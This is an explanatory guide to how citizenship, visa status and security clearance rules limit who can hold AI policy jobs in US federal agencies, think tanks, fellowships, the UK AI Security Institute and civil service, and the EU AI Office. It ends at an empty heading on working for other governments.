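# Citizenship, nationality and security clearances as constraints on AI policy careers

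## What do US citizenship and security clearance rules require?

AI policy is the work of deciding how governments fund, buy, regulate and restrict artificial intelligence. In the United States, much of this work happens inside federal agencies, which hire few non-citizens. Some agency posts also require a security clearance, a government's decision that a person may have access to classified information. Universities, companies and think tanks (research organisations outside government that develop and promote policy proposals) are freer to hire non-citizens, and many do. Nationality therefore limits where a person can work on AI policy in the US, though less than the wording of many job adverts suggests.

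The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies companies may send abroad. Since 2022 the US has used these controls to limit China's access to advanced AI chips. A British researcher in Washington might hold an H-1B, a temporary work visa for skilled jobs that ties its holder to an employer. She could study the chip rules at a think tank, publish a proposal to tighten them and explain it to the Bureau's officials in person, but she ordinarily could not become one of those officials. Most posts at the Bureau would be closed to her even if she had a green card, which would make her a lawful permanent resident, free to live and work in the country indefinitely.

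### Four tests that job adverts blur

Job adverts often ask in a single line for someone who can work in the US and obtain a clearance. This combines four separate questions: whether the applicant has permission to work, is a citizen, could get a clearance, and is someone the employer would prefer to hire. A researcher on an H-1B visa has permission to work but could be ruled out on any of the other three.

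Immigration law governs **permission to work** and forbids employers to knowingly hire anyone without it. An archived help page from USAJOBS, the federal government's recruitment site, lists three groups who have it: citizens and nationals, immigrants whose legal category carries permission (mostly green card holders), and individuals whom the immigration authorities have specifically authorised. According to the page, permission to work does not remove the separate limits on federal hiring.

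The **citizenship** limits come from two sources, one of which is a presidential order. *Executive Order 11935* (Ford, 1976) barred agencies from appointing anyone but a citizen or national to the competitive service, the large body of federal posts filled through open, merit-based hiring. ("National" adds very few people, chiefly those born in American Samoa.) The rule still stands, almost word for word, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Citizenship* section. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, may authorise a foreigner's appointment to a temporary post, or in a specific case where the efficiency of the service requires it. A companion section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) allows such appointments only "in rare cases", so job-seekers can't count on one.

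Congress's annual spending acts also restrict which employees agencies may pay, whatever the hiring rules allow. The administration's proposed wording for fiscal year 2027, in the White House's *General Provisions Government-Wide* (2026), would stop agencies from paying anyone stationed in the continental US who is neither a citizen nor a person owing allegiance to the country. It exempts people already in post, temporary translators, short emergency field work and foreign wildland firefighters, none of which helps an AI policy analyst. This wording is not law. Earlier acts also let agencies pay green card holders who were seeking citizenship, along with some refugees and people with asylum. Whether an agency can pay a green card holder therefore depends on the act in force that year.

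*Employment of Non-Citizens*, a federal guidance page archived in 2009, lists three hurdles for non-citizens seeking jobs in the competitive service: immigration law, the spending act and the executive order. Only the first two apply to senior executives and to the excepted service, which agencies fill outside the standard competitive process, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Federal Employment of Non-Citizens Detailed Policy Information with Citations*, archived in 2004. A green card holder might therefore qualify for an excepted post if the year's spending act permits it. But agencies can set stricter rules of their own. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most federal background checks, employs only citizens, according to its *FAQs*.

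A separate rule, Executive Order 12968 of 1995, governs eligibility for a clearance and generally limits access to classified information to citizens. Many federal jobs require citizenship but no clearance. Jobs that require a clearance are almost never open to noncitizens, so when an advert lists the ability to obtain a clearance as a requirement, applicants in practice need to be citizens, even if the advert doesn't mention citizenship.

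Applicants most often mistake **the employer's own preference** for a legal requirement. Private employers have less freedom to choose by citizenship than their adverts sometimes imply. Section 1324b of title 8 of the US Code forbids employers with four or more staff to reject citizens, nationals, refugees, people with asylum or recent green card holders because of their citizenship status. Green card holders lose this protection if they do not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. An employer may insist on citizenship where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, and may choose a citizen over an equally qualified non-citizen. The citizenship-status rule does not protect people on temporary visas, so a think tank that declines to sponsor the British researcher has broken no law.

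Export control rules use another category, "US persons", which employers regularly confuse with citizenship in job adverts. Under the Export Administration Regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the US counts as an export to that person's country, and the employer may need a licence first. But the regulations treat green card holders, refugees and people with asylum as US persons, like citizens. A company can cite these rules as a reason to ask about an applicant's status, but not as a reason to reject a green card holder. The regulations don't cover published information, so they seldom affect analysts who work from public sources.

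The leading AI companies handle sensitive technology, and the debate there is about how cautious they should be. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that US labs can protect national security by vetting staff according to risk while still recruiting the best researchers from abroad. Labs would adopt this approach voluntarily, within the limits that discrimination and export law already set.

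### How a clearance works

Clearances come in three levels, based on how much harm unauthorised disclosure would do to national security: damage for Confidential material, serious damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Stricter standards apply to sensitive compartmented information, which concerns intelligence sources and methods, and to special access programmes. Both are usually found at the Top Secret level.

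People cannot apply for a security clearance on their own, so a career-changer cannot get one in advance as a credential. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), an agency first decides that a post needs access to classified material, then makes someone a conditional offer, and only then requests an investigation. For a contractor's employee, the company must also persuade its client agency that the employee needs access. The government pays for the investigation. In 2023, DCSA charged agencies $420 for the investigation that typically supports a Secret clearance and $5,410 for the one that supports Top Secret.

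After receiving an offer, applicants fill in a questionnaire, traditionally Standard Form 86, which asks about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and police records. A simpler form is slowly replacing it. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting reform, counted just over 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026. On either form, applicants should answer everything truthfully, because they can be denied a clearance for omitting a fact that would not itself have disqualified them. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026) repeat this advice under almost every heading of *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*, a guide that the research organisation RAND prepared for the government.

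The agency then runs some quick checks and may let the person start work based on the results. About 80% of people going through vetting do not have to wait for the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). However, that figure covers every kind of federal vetting, including for posts with no classified access, and only about half of agencies supplied data in the previous quarter.

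Investigators check the form against records, talk to the applicant's friends, neighbours and colleagues, and often interview the applicant. Some intelligence agencies also require a polygraph or a psychological evaluation. The investigators then pass the file to an adjudicator, who decides whether to grant the clearance. DCSA adjudicators make 85% of federal clearance decisions, according to the agency's *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

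The adjudicator applies Security Executive Agent Directive 4, a 2017 directive with 13 guidelines. They cover:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
- personal conduct, sexual behaviour and criminal conduct
- finances, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions
- the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology

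Each guideline describes a concern, the circumstances that raise it and the conditions that can ease it. Very few facts disqualify an applicant on their own. Adjudicators weigh the whole record, including how serious a problem was, how long ago it happened and whether the applicant disclosed it. Applicants who are denied a clearance can appeal within the agency, but courts generally will not review the decision. Those who are granted one enter continuous vetting, a system of automated record checks that has largely replaced periodic reinvestigations.

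Reported processing times depend on which applicants are counted. The Performance Accountability Council's figures cover national security posts across the executive branch and are grouped by risk, with Secret clearances in the moderate tier and Top Secret in the high tier. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with clearances, reported DCSA's 2026 figures for contractor staff. The Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* page gives a single average for its own applicants.

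| Figures from | What they cover | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance Accountability Council | Executive branch, January to March 2026, fastest 90% of cases | about 85 days | about 148 days |
| ClearanceJobs | Contractors' staff, 2026, average of all cases | 197 days | 243 days |
| Intelligence Community | Applicants to intelligence agencies, average for the whole process | 9–12 months | 9–12 months |

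One of the first two rows leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, which lowers its average considerably, so the gap between them does not show that contractors wait twice as long. Officials have begun to drop that method for this reason. Even by that method, the government takes much longer than its targets of 40 days for the moderate tier and 75 for the high one. For contractors seeking Top Secret clearance, the longest stage is the decision itself, which takes 126 of the 243 days. None of these numbers is very reliable. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found inaccurate timeliness statistics in the data for the third quarter of fiscal year 2024, some caused by a DCSA calculation error. Someone planning a move into a Top Secret post would be wise to allow eight months to a year, and longer if they have lived abroad.

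### The narrow exception for non-citizens

Executive Order 12968 lets an agency give a non-citizen limited access to classified information. According to the Congressional Research Service, the circumstances must be "compelling", the person must have special expertise, and investigators must be able to examine the previous ten years of the person's life. The order limits access to specific programmes or projects, and to the level of information the US would release to the person's own country, so the exception is far more useful to a British cryptographer than to a Chinese one.

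This is for agencies that already want a particular expert. It is not a clearance, and a non-citizen cannot use it to qualify for an advertised job that requires one.

### Foreign relatives and second passports

For naturalised citizens, the harder questions come from the guidelines on foreign influence and foreign preference. Foreign influence concerns people and property abroad that another government might use to pressure the applicant. Foreign preference concerns signs that the applicant favours another country over the US.

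Applicants have to list foreign nationals with whom they have close or continuing contact and to whom they are bound by affection, influence, common interests or obligation. This includes a parent abroad but may not include a cousin who sends a card at New Year, and Walsh and colleagues suggest asking the security office when in doubt. Relatives who have become US citizens are not foreign nationals for this purpose. Substantial property or business interests abroad can raise the same concern as foreign relatives. The country involved affects how adjudicators judge a tie, but there is no blacklist of countries.

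The current directive does not require dual citizens to renounce their other citizenship or surrender their foreign passport to get a clearance. Walsh and colleagues are explicit that dual citizenship does not in itself disqualify anyone, whichever country is involved. Before 2017, some departments, including the Pentagon, did require dual citizens to do one or the other. Kyzer, who writes for ClearanceJobs, agrees that these demands "have largely gone away", and notes that officials had come to see renunciation as impractical and sometimes counterproductive. Some career guides still warn that a clearance may require giving up another nationality, perhaps because official guidance is so poor. In a companion study, *Insights and Tools to Improve the Applicant Experience*, Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026) found that unclear government information drives some applicants to unofficial and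 sometimes unreliable sources.

A little of the warning still holds. Individual agencies may set stricter standards for sensitive posts, and a willingness to renounce the foreign citizenship can count in the applicant's favour if an adjudicator has doubts about foreign preference. Kyzer says that a second citizenship inherited through family looks better than one kept for benefits from a foreign government. The directive also treats it as a concern if dual citizens fail to disclose a foreign passport when required, or enter or leave the US without using their American one.

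Two hypothetical economists became US citizens in the same month, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has offered each of them a post that needs a Top Secret clearance. One grew up in Britain and the other in China, and each has parents who still live there. Both economists meet the citizenship requirement, and both must list their parents on the clearance form.

The British-born applicant may have more to explain about foreign preference than the Chinese-born applicant, because she probably holds two passports. He has most likely already lost his Chinese nationality, since China does not allow dual citizenship. Her inherited citizenship should still cause little difficulty if she declares it openly.

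On foreign influence, by contrast, he has the harder case. The adjudicator has to consider whether a foreign government could, and would want to, influence the applicant through the parents. Britain is a close ally, so the concern about her should fade quickly unless her father works for, say, a British intelligence agency or a chip firm that the Bureau regulates. China is the main target of the controls he would be helping to write, and its government has the motive and the means to put pressure on his parents. He can answer that concern with evidence that his parents are retired and never worked for the state or the army, that neither side depends on the other for money, and that his home, career and closest relationships are in the US. Those facts may be enough, since the directive doesn't bar applicants with relatives in China, but a different agency with stricter rules of its own might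 still refuse him. He should also expect to wait longer, because DCSA warns that foreign contacts and extensive travel lengthen an investigation.

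## Which US AI policy jobs can a non-citizen hold?

Non-citizens can do most kinds of AI policy work in the United States outside the federal government, though their options depend on their immigration status. Students and temporary workers need a job that fits the terms of their visa, while green card holders can take almost any private job.

The table shows the usual position. Individual employers can be stricter.

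| Employer | Student | Temporary worker | Green card holder | Citizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House and federal agencies | Occasional unpaid work | Almost nothing | A few posts outside the competitive service | All posts, some with a clearance |
| Congress | Rare exceptions | Rare exceptions | Staff jobs, if the office agrees | All staff jobs |
| State governments | Some jobs just after a degree | Jobs where the state will sponsor a visa | Most jobs | All jobs |
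| Think tanks, universities, advocacy groups, AI companies | Internships, then one to three years after a degree | Jobs where the employer will sponsor a visa | Nearly all jobs | All jobs, some with a clearance |
| Government contractors | As above, if the contract allows | As above, if the contract allows | Most unclassified work | All jobs, some with a clearance |

### Federal, congressional and state jobs

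Most executive branch jobs require citizenship, according to *International Students, Permanent Residents, Undocumented Students*, a page on the federal careers site Go Government. Students and temporary workers face a second barrier because the annual spending act in effect stops agencies from sponsoring work visas, as Harvard Law School explains in a guide for non-citizens seeking public interest law jobs. Agencies may accept unpaid volunteers who already have permission to work, but few recent graduates can afford to volunteer.

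Green card holders have slightly more options. Agencies hire lawyers outside the competitive service, so a lawyer with a green card could in principle draft AI rules at a regulator if that year's spending act lets the agency pay her. In practice, agencies prefer citizens unless the candidate has a rare skill. According to Harvard Law School, some agencies that used to consider non-citizens have stopped because they have plenty of qualified American applicants.

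The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models for the government, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. It follows the usual federal hiring rules, so its staff jobs probably require citizenship. The institute has long hosted foreign guest researchers who are not federal employees, and a foreign specialist could ask whether CAISI does too.

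White House jobs are harder still to get, because many involve classified material. Even White House Fellows, who spend a year working for senior officials, must be eligible for a Top Secret clearance, according to the program's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Congress is more open to non-citizens. Much of the work on AI bills requires no clearance, and congressional offices can hire green card holders and, occasionally, people on temporary visas. But each office does its own hiring, and some prefer citizens. A green card holder may also need to check whether that year's spending act affects her pay.

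State governments seldom require citizenship, though some posts do. The usual obstacle is that few state or local budgets cover visa sponsorship, which matters much less to a green card holder. Because states pass their own AI laws, she could be drafting or enforcing rules for a state years before a federal agency would hire her.

### Contractors, universities, advocacy groups and companies

Contractors sell research and technical help to federal agencies. Some contracts restrict the work to citizens or people with clearances, and others don't. A large contractor may have both kinds, so applicants should ask which project a job is attached to.

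Universities are usually the easiest employers for a foreigner. They have experience with visas, and they can sponsor H-1B workers without entering the annual lottery described below. They can also host researchers on J-1 exchange visas, in some cases for up to five years.

Advocacy groups may hire non-citizens, who can meet officials and lobby for a bill as citizens can. But federal law bars people on temporary visas from donating to campaigns or helping to decide how a group spends money on elections, though it allows green card holders to do both. Only citizens can run for federal office.

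AI companies routinely sponsor visas for engineers and can do the same for policy staff. The main exceptions are jobs on projects for defence and intelligence agencies, which may require a security clearance.

### Are think tanks closed to foreigners?

No general law requires Washington think tanks to hire only Americans, and some recruit abroad. GovAI, which studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI, has offices in Washington and London and accepts applications from anywhere. The Horizon Institute for Public Service advertised a Washington job, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (deadline February 2026), with visa sponsorship and a salary of at least $90,000. Horizon is a nonprofit that trains people for policy jobs, so it is only a rough guide to what think tanks do.

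A search found no current job adverts from RAND, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) or the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), all prominent in AI policy, so it is unclear which of their roles now ask for citizenship, clearance eligibility or existing permission to work. In past rounds, RAND's AI policy fellowship required candidates to be eligible for a US or British clearance, and those relying on a US clearance had to be US citizens. RAND does a great deal of defence research, so this condition may not be a good guide to its other jobs.

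A non-citizen's eligibility can depend on where they live. The Wilson Center's *Research Fellowship Competition FAQs* describe a remote fellowship open to people of any nationality who live outside the US. Applicants living in the US must be citizens or green card holders. A British researcher could therefore apply from London, but not while living in Washington on an H-1B visa.

Think tanks don't generally require citizenship, but needing a visa can make it harder to get hired. Harvard Law School cites a 2024 estimate that an employer typically spends about $10,000 on a first H-1B petition, and $18,000 to $33,000 in total once it files for an extension. A small nonprofit with good American applicants may not want to pay that. Other employers have never considered sponsoring a visa, so it helps to raise the subject early, while there is still time to arrange one.

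### Fellowships

Fellowships give many newcomers their first policy job, but they are often less open to foreigners than permanent jobs. An organisation may sponsor a visa for an employee it hopes to keep for years, but not for a fellow who will leave after three months.

The Horizon Fellowship pays specialists in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies to work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. Fellows starting in 2027 must be eligible to work in the US, according to Rutgers University. For the 2025 cohort, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy* listed the eligible groups as citizens, green card holders and students on optional practical training, a period of permitted work linked to a US degree. Horizon has not sponsored visas for its fellows, but has said it might be able to accommodate Australians, Canadians and Mexicans, who have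 access to special work visas.

Non-citizens accepted into the Horizon Fellowship will find it easiest to be matched with think tanks. This doesn't further limit the least experienced applicants, because junior fellows can work only at think tanks, whatever their nationality, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Junior fellows typically have less than three years' experience and no PhD.

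In 2022, TechCongress, which places people with technical skills in congressional offices, accepted green card holders and anyone else with unrestricted permission to work. It now requires citizenship, according to its *Application & Fellowship Resources*, except for people who have or are eligible for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, a programme that protects from deportation some immigrants who arrived as children. Fellows do not need a security clearance, so the citizenship rule is TechCongress's own.

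GovAI's Washington fellowship offers three months of supervised research. The *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* is open only to people who already have the right to work in the US, and GovAI does not sponsor visas for it. Applications for the summer 2027 round closed in November 2026, and later rounds will probably have the same work-authorization requirement. By contrast, GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, held in London, offered to sponsor three-month work visas.

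Two other programmes can be done mostly or entirely remotely. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* allows fellows to work remotely, but all must attend a nearly two-week opening event in Washington, so those based abroad still need a suitable visa. For its part-time online Career Accelerator, Horizon generally expects participants to have permission to work in the US but will consider exceptional international applicants, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026).

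Older advice may also mention the technology policy fellowship that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, launched in 2021. It accepted non-citizens who did not need visa sponsorship, but it no longer runs.

### From student visa to citizenship

Many foreigners who settle in the US get a student visa, then a temporary work visa, then a green card and finally citizenship. Some skip the student visa, the work visa or both.

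The F-1 student visa has no annual cap. Its holders can work on campus for up to 20 hours a week in term time, and many degrees also allow internships elsewhere. After graduating, they can usually work for a year on optional practical training, in a job directly related to their degree. Graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) can extend this to three years. Some universities classify quantitative policy degrees as STEM, which matters to applicants choosing between courses because the two extra years give an employer much more time to arrange the next visa.

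That next visa is often an H-1B, which lasts three years and can usually be extended to six. The employer must apply for it and pay at least the prevailing wage. Congress caps new H-1Bs at 85,000 a year and reserves 20,000 of those for people with advanced degrees from US universities. The government allocates them by lottery. Universities, nonprofits affiliated with them and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the cap. Immigration officials decide case by case whether a think tank qualifies for the exemption. H-1B workers who lose their jobs have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor or another way to stay.

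The O-1 visa avoids the H-1B lottery and has no fixed limit on renewals, but applicants must show that they are among the leading people in their field. Canadians and Mexicans can use the TN visa, and Australians the E-3. Like student visas but unlike the H-1B, the TN and E-3 are meant for people who intend to leave, so holders should see a lawyer before they apply for a green card.

#### What has changed since September 2025

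In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas. A federal judge struck it down in June 2026 after 20 states sued (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). In July, Raymond (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* that an appeals court had refused to suspend the order.

In August the administration proposed a replacement H-1B fee of $103,265, which Stoddard (2026), in *Trump administration proposes over $103K fee for new H-1B worker visas*, described as a way to help fund the immigration system. In September the president extended the original fee order to 21 September 2027 (*Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Anderson (2026), in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, pointed out that the courts had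 blocked the fee the president was renewing. Employers should check the fee's status before making an offer.

The 2025 order made no general exception to the fee for nonprofits or universities, even those exempt from the H-1B cap. But official guidance that October applied the fee mainly to workers outside the US and exempted employers moving someone from a student visa to an H-1B inside the country. If the courts revive the fee on those terms, a think tank could still hire a foreign Georgetown graduate without paying it, but might have to pay $100,000 to bring in an equally qualified candidate from London.

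In December 2025, the government adopted a rule that weights the H-1B visa lottery by salary. A candidate gets up to four entries, depending on how their salary compares with local pay for the same occupation. Junior analysts on modest salaries get the worst odds, unless their employer is exempt from the visa cap and so doesn't use the lottery. IFP (2024), a collection of immigration resources from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, includes objections to the rule as it was proposed.

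### How long citizenship takes

Suppose a British student starts a two-year master's degree in Washington in 2027. She graduates in 2029, works for a year on optional practical training and then moves to an H-1B. Her employer sponsors her for a green card, which arrives three years later, in 2033. She must normally hold it for five years before applying for **naturalisation**, the process of becoming a citizen, and the application takes about another year. She becomes a citizen in 2039, twelve years after arriving.

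This is an illustration, not a forecast. The green card is the most uncertain stage. In the table, only that stage and what follows from it change.

| Illustrative route | Green card | Citizenship |
|---|---|---|
| Employer sponsors her, three-year wait | 2033 | 2039 |
| She marries a US citizen in 2029 | 2030 | 2034 |
| She petitions for herself and succeeds by 2030 | 2030 | 2036 |
| Employer sponsors her, ten-year wait | 2040 | 2046 |

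Marriage to a US citizen shortens the route to citizenship. Green cards for citizens' spouses have no annual cap, and a spouse can apply for citizenship after three years instead of five if the couple have been married and living together throughout.

For most employment-based green cards, an employer has to sponsor the applicant, test the job market and show that no qualified American is available. Applicants can avoid this by self-petitioning in one of two categories. The first is for people of extraordinary ability. The second, the National Interest Waiver, is for people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability who can show that their work has substantial merit and national importance, that they are well placed to do it, and that the country would benefit from waiving the usual job offer and market test. An AI policy researcher might be able to make that case with publications and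 letters from officials who have used her work, though a new graduate would find it hard.

Applicants from any one country can normally receive at most 7% of each year's green cards in the capped employment and family categories, so people from India and China can wait many years, sometimes decades. The limit generally depends on where applicants were born, so someone born in Delhi who later became British would still join the Indian queue. These country caps don't apply to spouses of US citizens. Travel bans and processing pauses, which the administration has changed several times since 2025, can also hold up applicants from particular countries.

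### What exclusion from government costs

People in US policy often alternate between government and outside organisations. A researcher might write about chip controls at a think tank, join the Commerce Department to work on them, and return to a think tank when the administration changes. TechCongress says about a third of its fellows stay in government afterwards, a third go to think tanks or other civil society groups, and a third go into industry. Its fellows have all worked in Congress, so they are not typical, but the figures suggest that people with government experience can move easily between sectors.

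A non-citizen can do only the part of such a career that is outside government. The British student in the example would be unable to take most executive branch jobs from 2029 to 2039. Many political appointments open up when new presidential terms begin in 2033 and 2037, and she would be ineligible for nearly all of them. Meanwhile, her American classmates could be learning how an agency reaches decisions, building contacts there and qualifying for more senior posts.

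How much she loses depends on what she wants to do. If she mainly wants to develop proposals, she can do that at a think tank the whole time, and her published work may help her enter government at a higher level in 2039. If she wants to write export rules at the Bureau of Industry and Security, she has to wait, and a post that requires a Top Secret clearance could take until 2040. From 2033, her green card would let her apply for jobs in Congress and state government without a visa sponsor.

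## What can people do in the UK, the EU or their home country?

Britain and the EU also restrict government jobs by nationality, but they exclude different people. An Indian citizen with permission to work in the UK can hold most British civil service posts, while a German who moved to London last year usually cannot. The German can apply to the EU's AI Office in Brussels, which is closed to the Indian citizen. An American with no other passport can apply for technical work in London but for almost no jobs in the EU institutions.

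### Technical and policy jobs at the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models and researches their risks for the UK government. In July 2026, ministers moved it from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government, according to the government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and will sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service nationality rules. Foreign nationals can therefore join more easily as engineers than as policy analysts.

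Some technical jobs are not research posts. In an advert that closed in August 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) sought a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* to plan research projects and deal with other parts of government. Candidates did not need to be machine learning researchers, and AISI said it might be able to take applicants of any nationality. Posts like this could suit someone who knows the technology well but wants to work close to policy.

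### Who can join the British civil service?

The full rules are in the Cabinet Office's *Annex A*, last updated in 2023. They start from a general ban on employing "aliens", which here means anyone who is not British, Irish, a Commonwealth citizen or a British protected person (a very small group). Citizens of India, Canada, Australia, Nigeria and the other Commonwealth countries are therefore eligible for any post the government has not reserved for UK nationals.

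Commonwealth applicants still need permission to work in the UK, according to the *Nationality Requirements* for the Civil Service's main graduate scheme, the Fast Stream. AISI mentions visa sponsorship only for technical roles, so an Indian policy analyst without a visa should ask about sponsorship before applying.

EU citizens lost their general access when Britain left the EU. Most of those who now qualify have status under the EU Settlement Scheme, which protects people who were living in the UK by the end of 2020 and some of their relatives. A German who arrived in 2025 would normally be an alien under the rules, just like an American.

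Under the Cabinet Office's rules, indefinite leave to remain, the British equivalent of a green card, helps only certain Europeans and Turkish workers whose rights date from before 2021, and some of their relatives. AISI's careers page also lists it as a way to meet the rules, but that description is too broad. An American who has settled in London should check with AISI before relying on it.

Departments can make an exception by issuing an aliens' certificate, which lasts five years and can be renewed. To issue one for a particular person, a department must show that no suitably qualified UK national is available or that the candidate has exceptional qualifications or experience. Many AI researchers could probably pass that test, though AISI does not say on its careers page whether it uses these certificates.

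#### Posts reserved for UK nationals

All posts in the three intelligence agencies, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, are reserved for UK nationals. This includes posts at the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ and works with AISI. Ministers can also reserve posts in defence intelligence or border control, or posts that involve sensitive security information, if they think the post requires special allegiance to the Crown.

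The Foreign Office is stricter still, requiring its staff in the UK to be British citizens and normally to have lived in the country for two of the previous ten years. A Canadian could work on AI regulation in a domestic department but could not negotiate an AI treaty as a British diplomat.

About 75% of UK civil service posts are open to Commonwealth and European nationals, according to the Cabinet Office's 2014 *Civil Service recruitment* page. The share may now be higher, since UK Security Vetting's *Vetting explained*, updated in October 2025, describes the reserved posts as "relatively few". Dual nationals can qualify through either citizenship, although some reserved posts carry extra conditions.

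### Why British vetting depends on residence

British vetting depends less on citizenship than the American system does, and more on how long the applicant has lived in the UK, because investigators rely heavily on British records and recent arrivals have few of them. A Security Check (SC), which allows regular access to Secret material, covers criminal, credit and MI5 records. Developed Vetting (DV), for regular access to Top Secret material, adds a long interview, a full review of the applicant's finances and interviews with referees.

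UK vetting staff still consider an applicant's citizenship and foreign connections, especially with countries that have difficult relations with the UK. As in the US, applicants need an employer to sponsor them, and in Britain that employer then owns the clearance, as UK Security Vetting's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* explains.

AISI has published conflicting figures for how much residence it expects. The programme manager advert and the *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* advert, which closed in July 2026, both listed five years of residence for SC, more than double the minimum on the careers page.

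| Source | SC | DV |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute careers page | 2 years or more | 10 years or more |
| AISI adverts that closed in July and August 2026 | 5 years | No figure |
| Another AI Security Institute advert, reposted on a jobs site | 2 years | About 5 years |

The official guidance does not settle how many years of UK residence a clearance requires. AISI's adverts refer applicants to the UK government's *National security vetting* page, which defines each level of clearance but gives no number of years. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) gives a range of 3 to 10 years, depending on the level, and says that a lack of UK residence is "not necessarily a bar". AISI's two-year figure is below that range, though the Cabinet Office may have relaxed its policy since 2018.

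For DV, ten years of UK residence looks like the safer assumption. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, asked applicants for one DV post to confirm that they had lived in the UK for ten years or explain where else they had been. For SC, applicants should follow the job advert, and anyone with between two and five years in the UK should ask AISI before giving up.

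These conditions limit AISI's openness to foreigners. An American engineer living in San Francisco meets the nationality condition for both 2026 posts, but would normally fail the residence condition. Not every AISI job requires vetting, so she would have a better chance at one that doesn't.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It can fine AI companies, demand information from them and order them to correct problems.

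In July 2026 it invited applications for about 40 jobs during 2027. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes four kinds of post:

- **Technology specialists** evaluate AI models and investigate possible breaches of the Act. The Commission wanted engineers and safety researchers, but also social scientists, auditors and forecasters.
- **Legal officers** need a law degree and two or three years' experience in EU digital, competition or product safety law.
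- **Operations specialists** coordinate the enforcement teams and their dealings with companies.
- **Paralegals** do legal research and manage case files.

Applicants must be citizens of an EU country, with a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second. The second language may be an obstacle for some native English speakers with Irish passports. Successful candidates become contract agents on fixed terms, not permanent officials. The first contract lasts a year, and the Commission can extend it to a maximum of six.

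The EU had not yet agreed to fund the jobs, so the Commission reserved the right to postpone or cancel recruitment once it knew the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. The call closed on 8 September 2026, but EU citizens who missed it can still register in the Commission's permanent database of contract staff candidates and watch for later notices.

The citizenship condition applies at senior levels too. When the AI Office advertised for a lead scientific adviser in 2024, it required at least 15 years' experience and accepted only EU citizens, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024). EU staff law permits exceptions, but they can provoke political opposition. In 2023 the Commission chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew after objections led by France.

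#### Has the citizenship rule made hiring harder?

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to a Commission reply to a member of the European Parliament, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That was fewer than planned. *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reported that in autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff, hoped to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, and had still not found a head for the safety unit.

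Transformer's interviewees blamed recruitment problems in Brussels on low pay compared with AI companies, a hiring process so slow that candidates took other jobs, and the small number of European experts willing to move there. They also described pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities, though this pressure is informal. *Make a Difference* (2026), the European Commission's notice for an AI Office legal post, encourages applications from under-represented countries, including Germany, Ireland and Poland, but reserves no jobs for their nationals.

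AISI, which hires foreigners, grew much faster than the AI Office and had about 250 staff by August 2025. But AISI also started with more than twice as much funding and could pay above normal civil service rates, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the difference in growth comes from the citizenship rule.

### Secondments and Brussels think tanks

A person on secondment works temporarily for one organisation while remaining employed by another. National ministries and regulators regularly lend staff to the Commission as "seconded national experts", usually for up to two years at first. The home employer keeps paying their salary and the Commission adds an allowance. An official at a German regulator could work at the AI Office this way without competing for a contract, if her employer agreed to release her.

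Secondment is little help to people from outside Europe. The Commission generally takes experts who are citizens of EU countries or of close partners such as Norway, and most come from public bodies that have their own nationality rules. AISI also takes people on secondment, though they may need the same vetting as its other staff.

Think tanks and advocacy groups in Brussels are private employers, so the citizenship rule for EU staff doesn't apply to them. An Indian researcher could analyse the AI Act for one of them if it got her a Belgian work permit. As in Washington, small groups may be reluctant to do so. The Commission's five-month traineeships go mainly to EU citizens, with a limited number of places for others.

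### Working for another government or an international body

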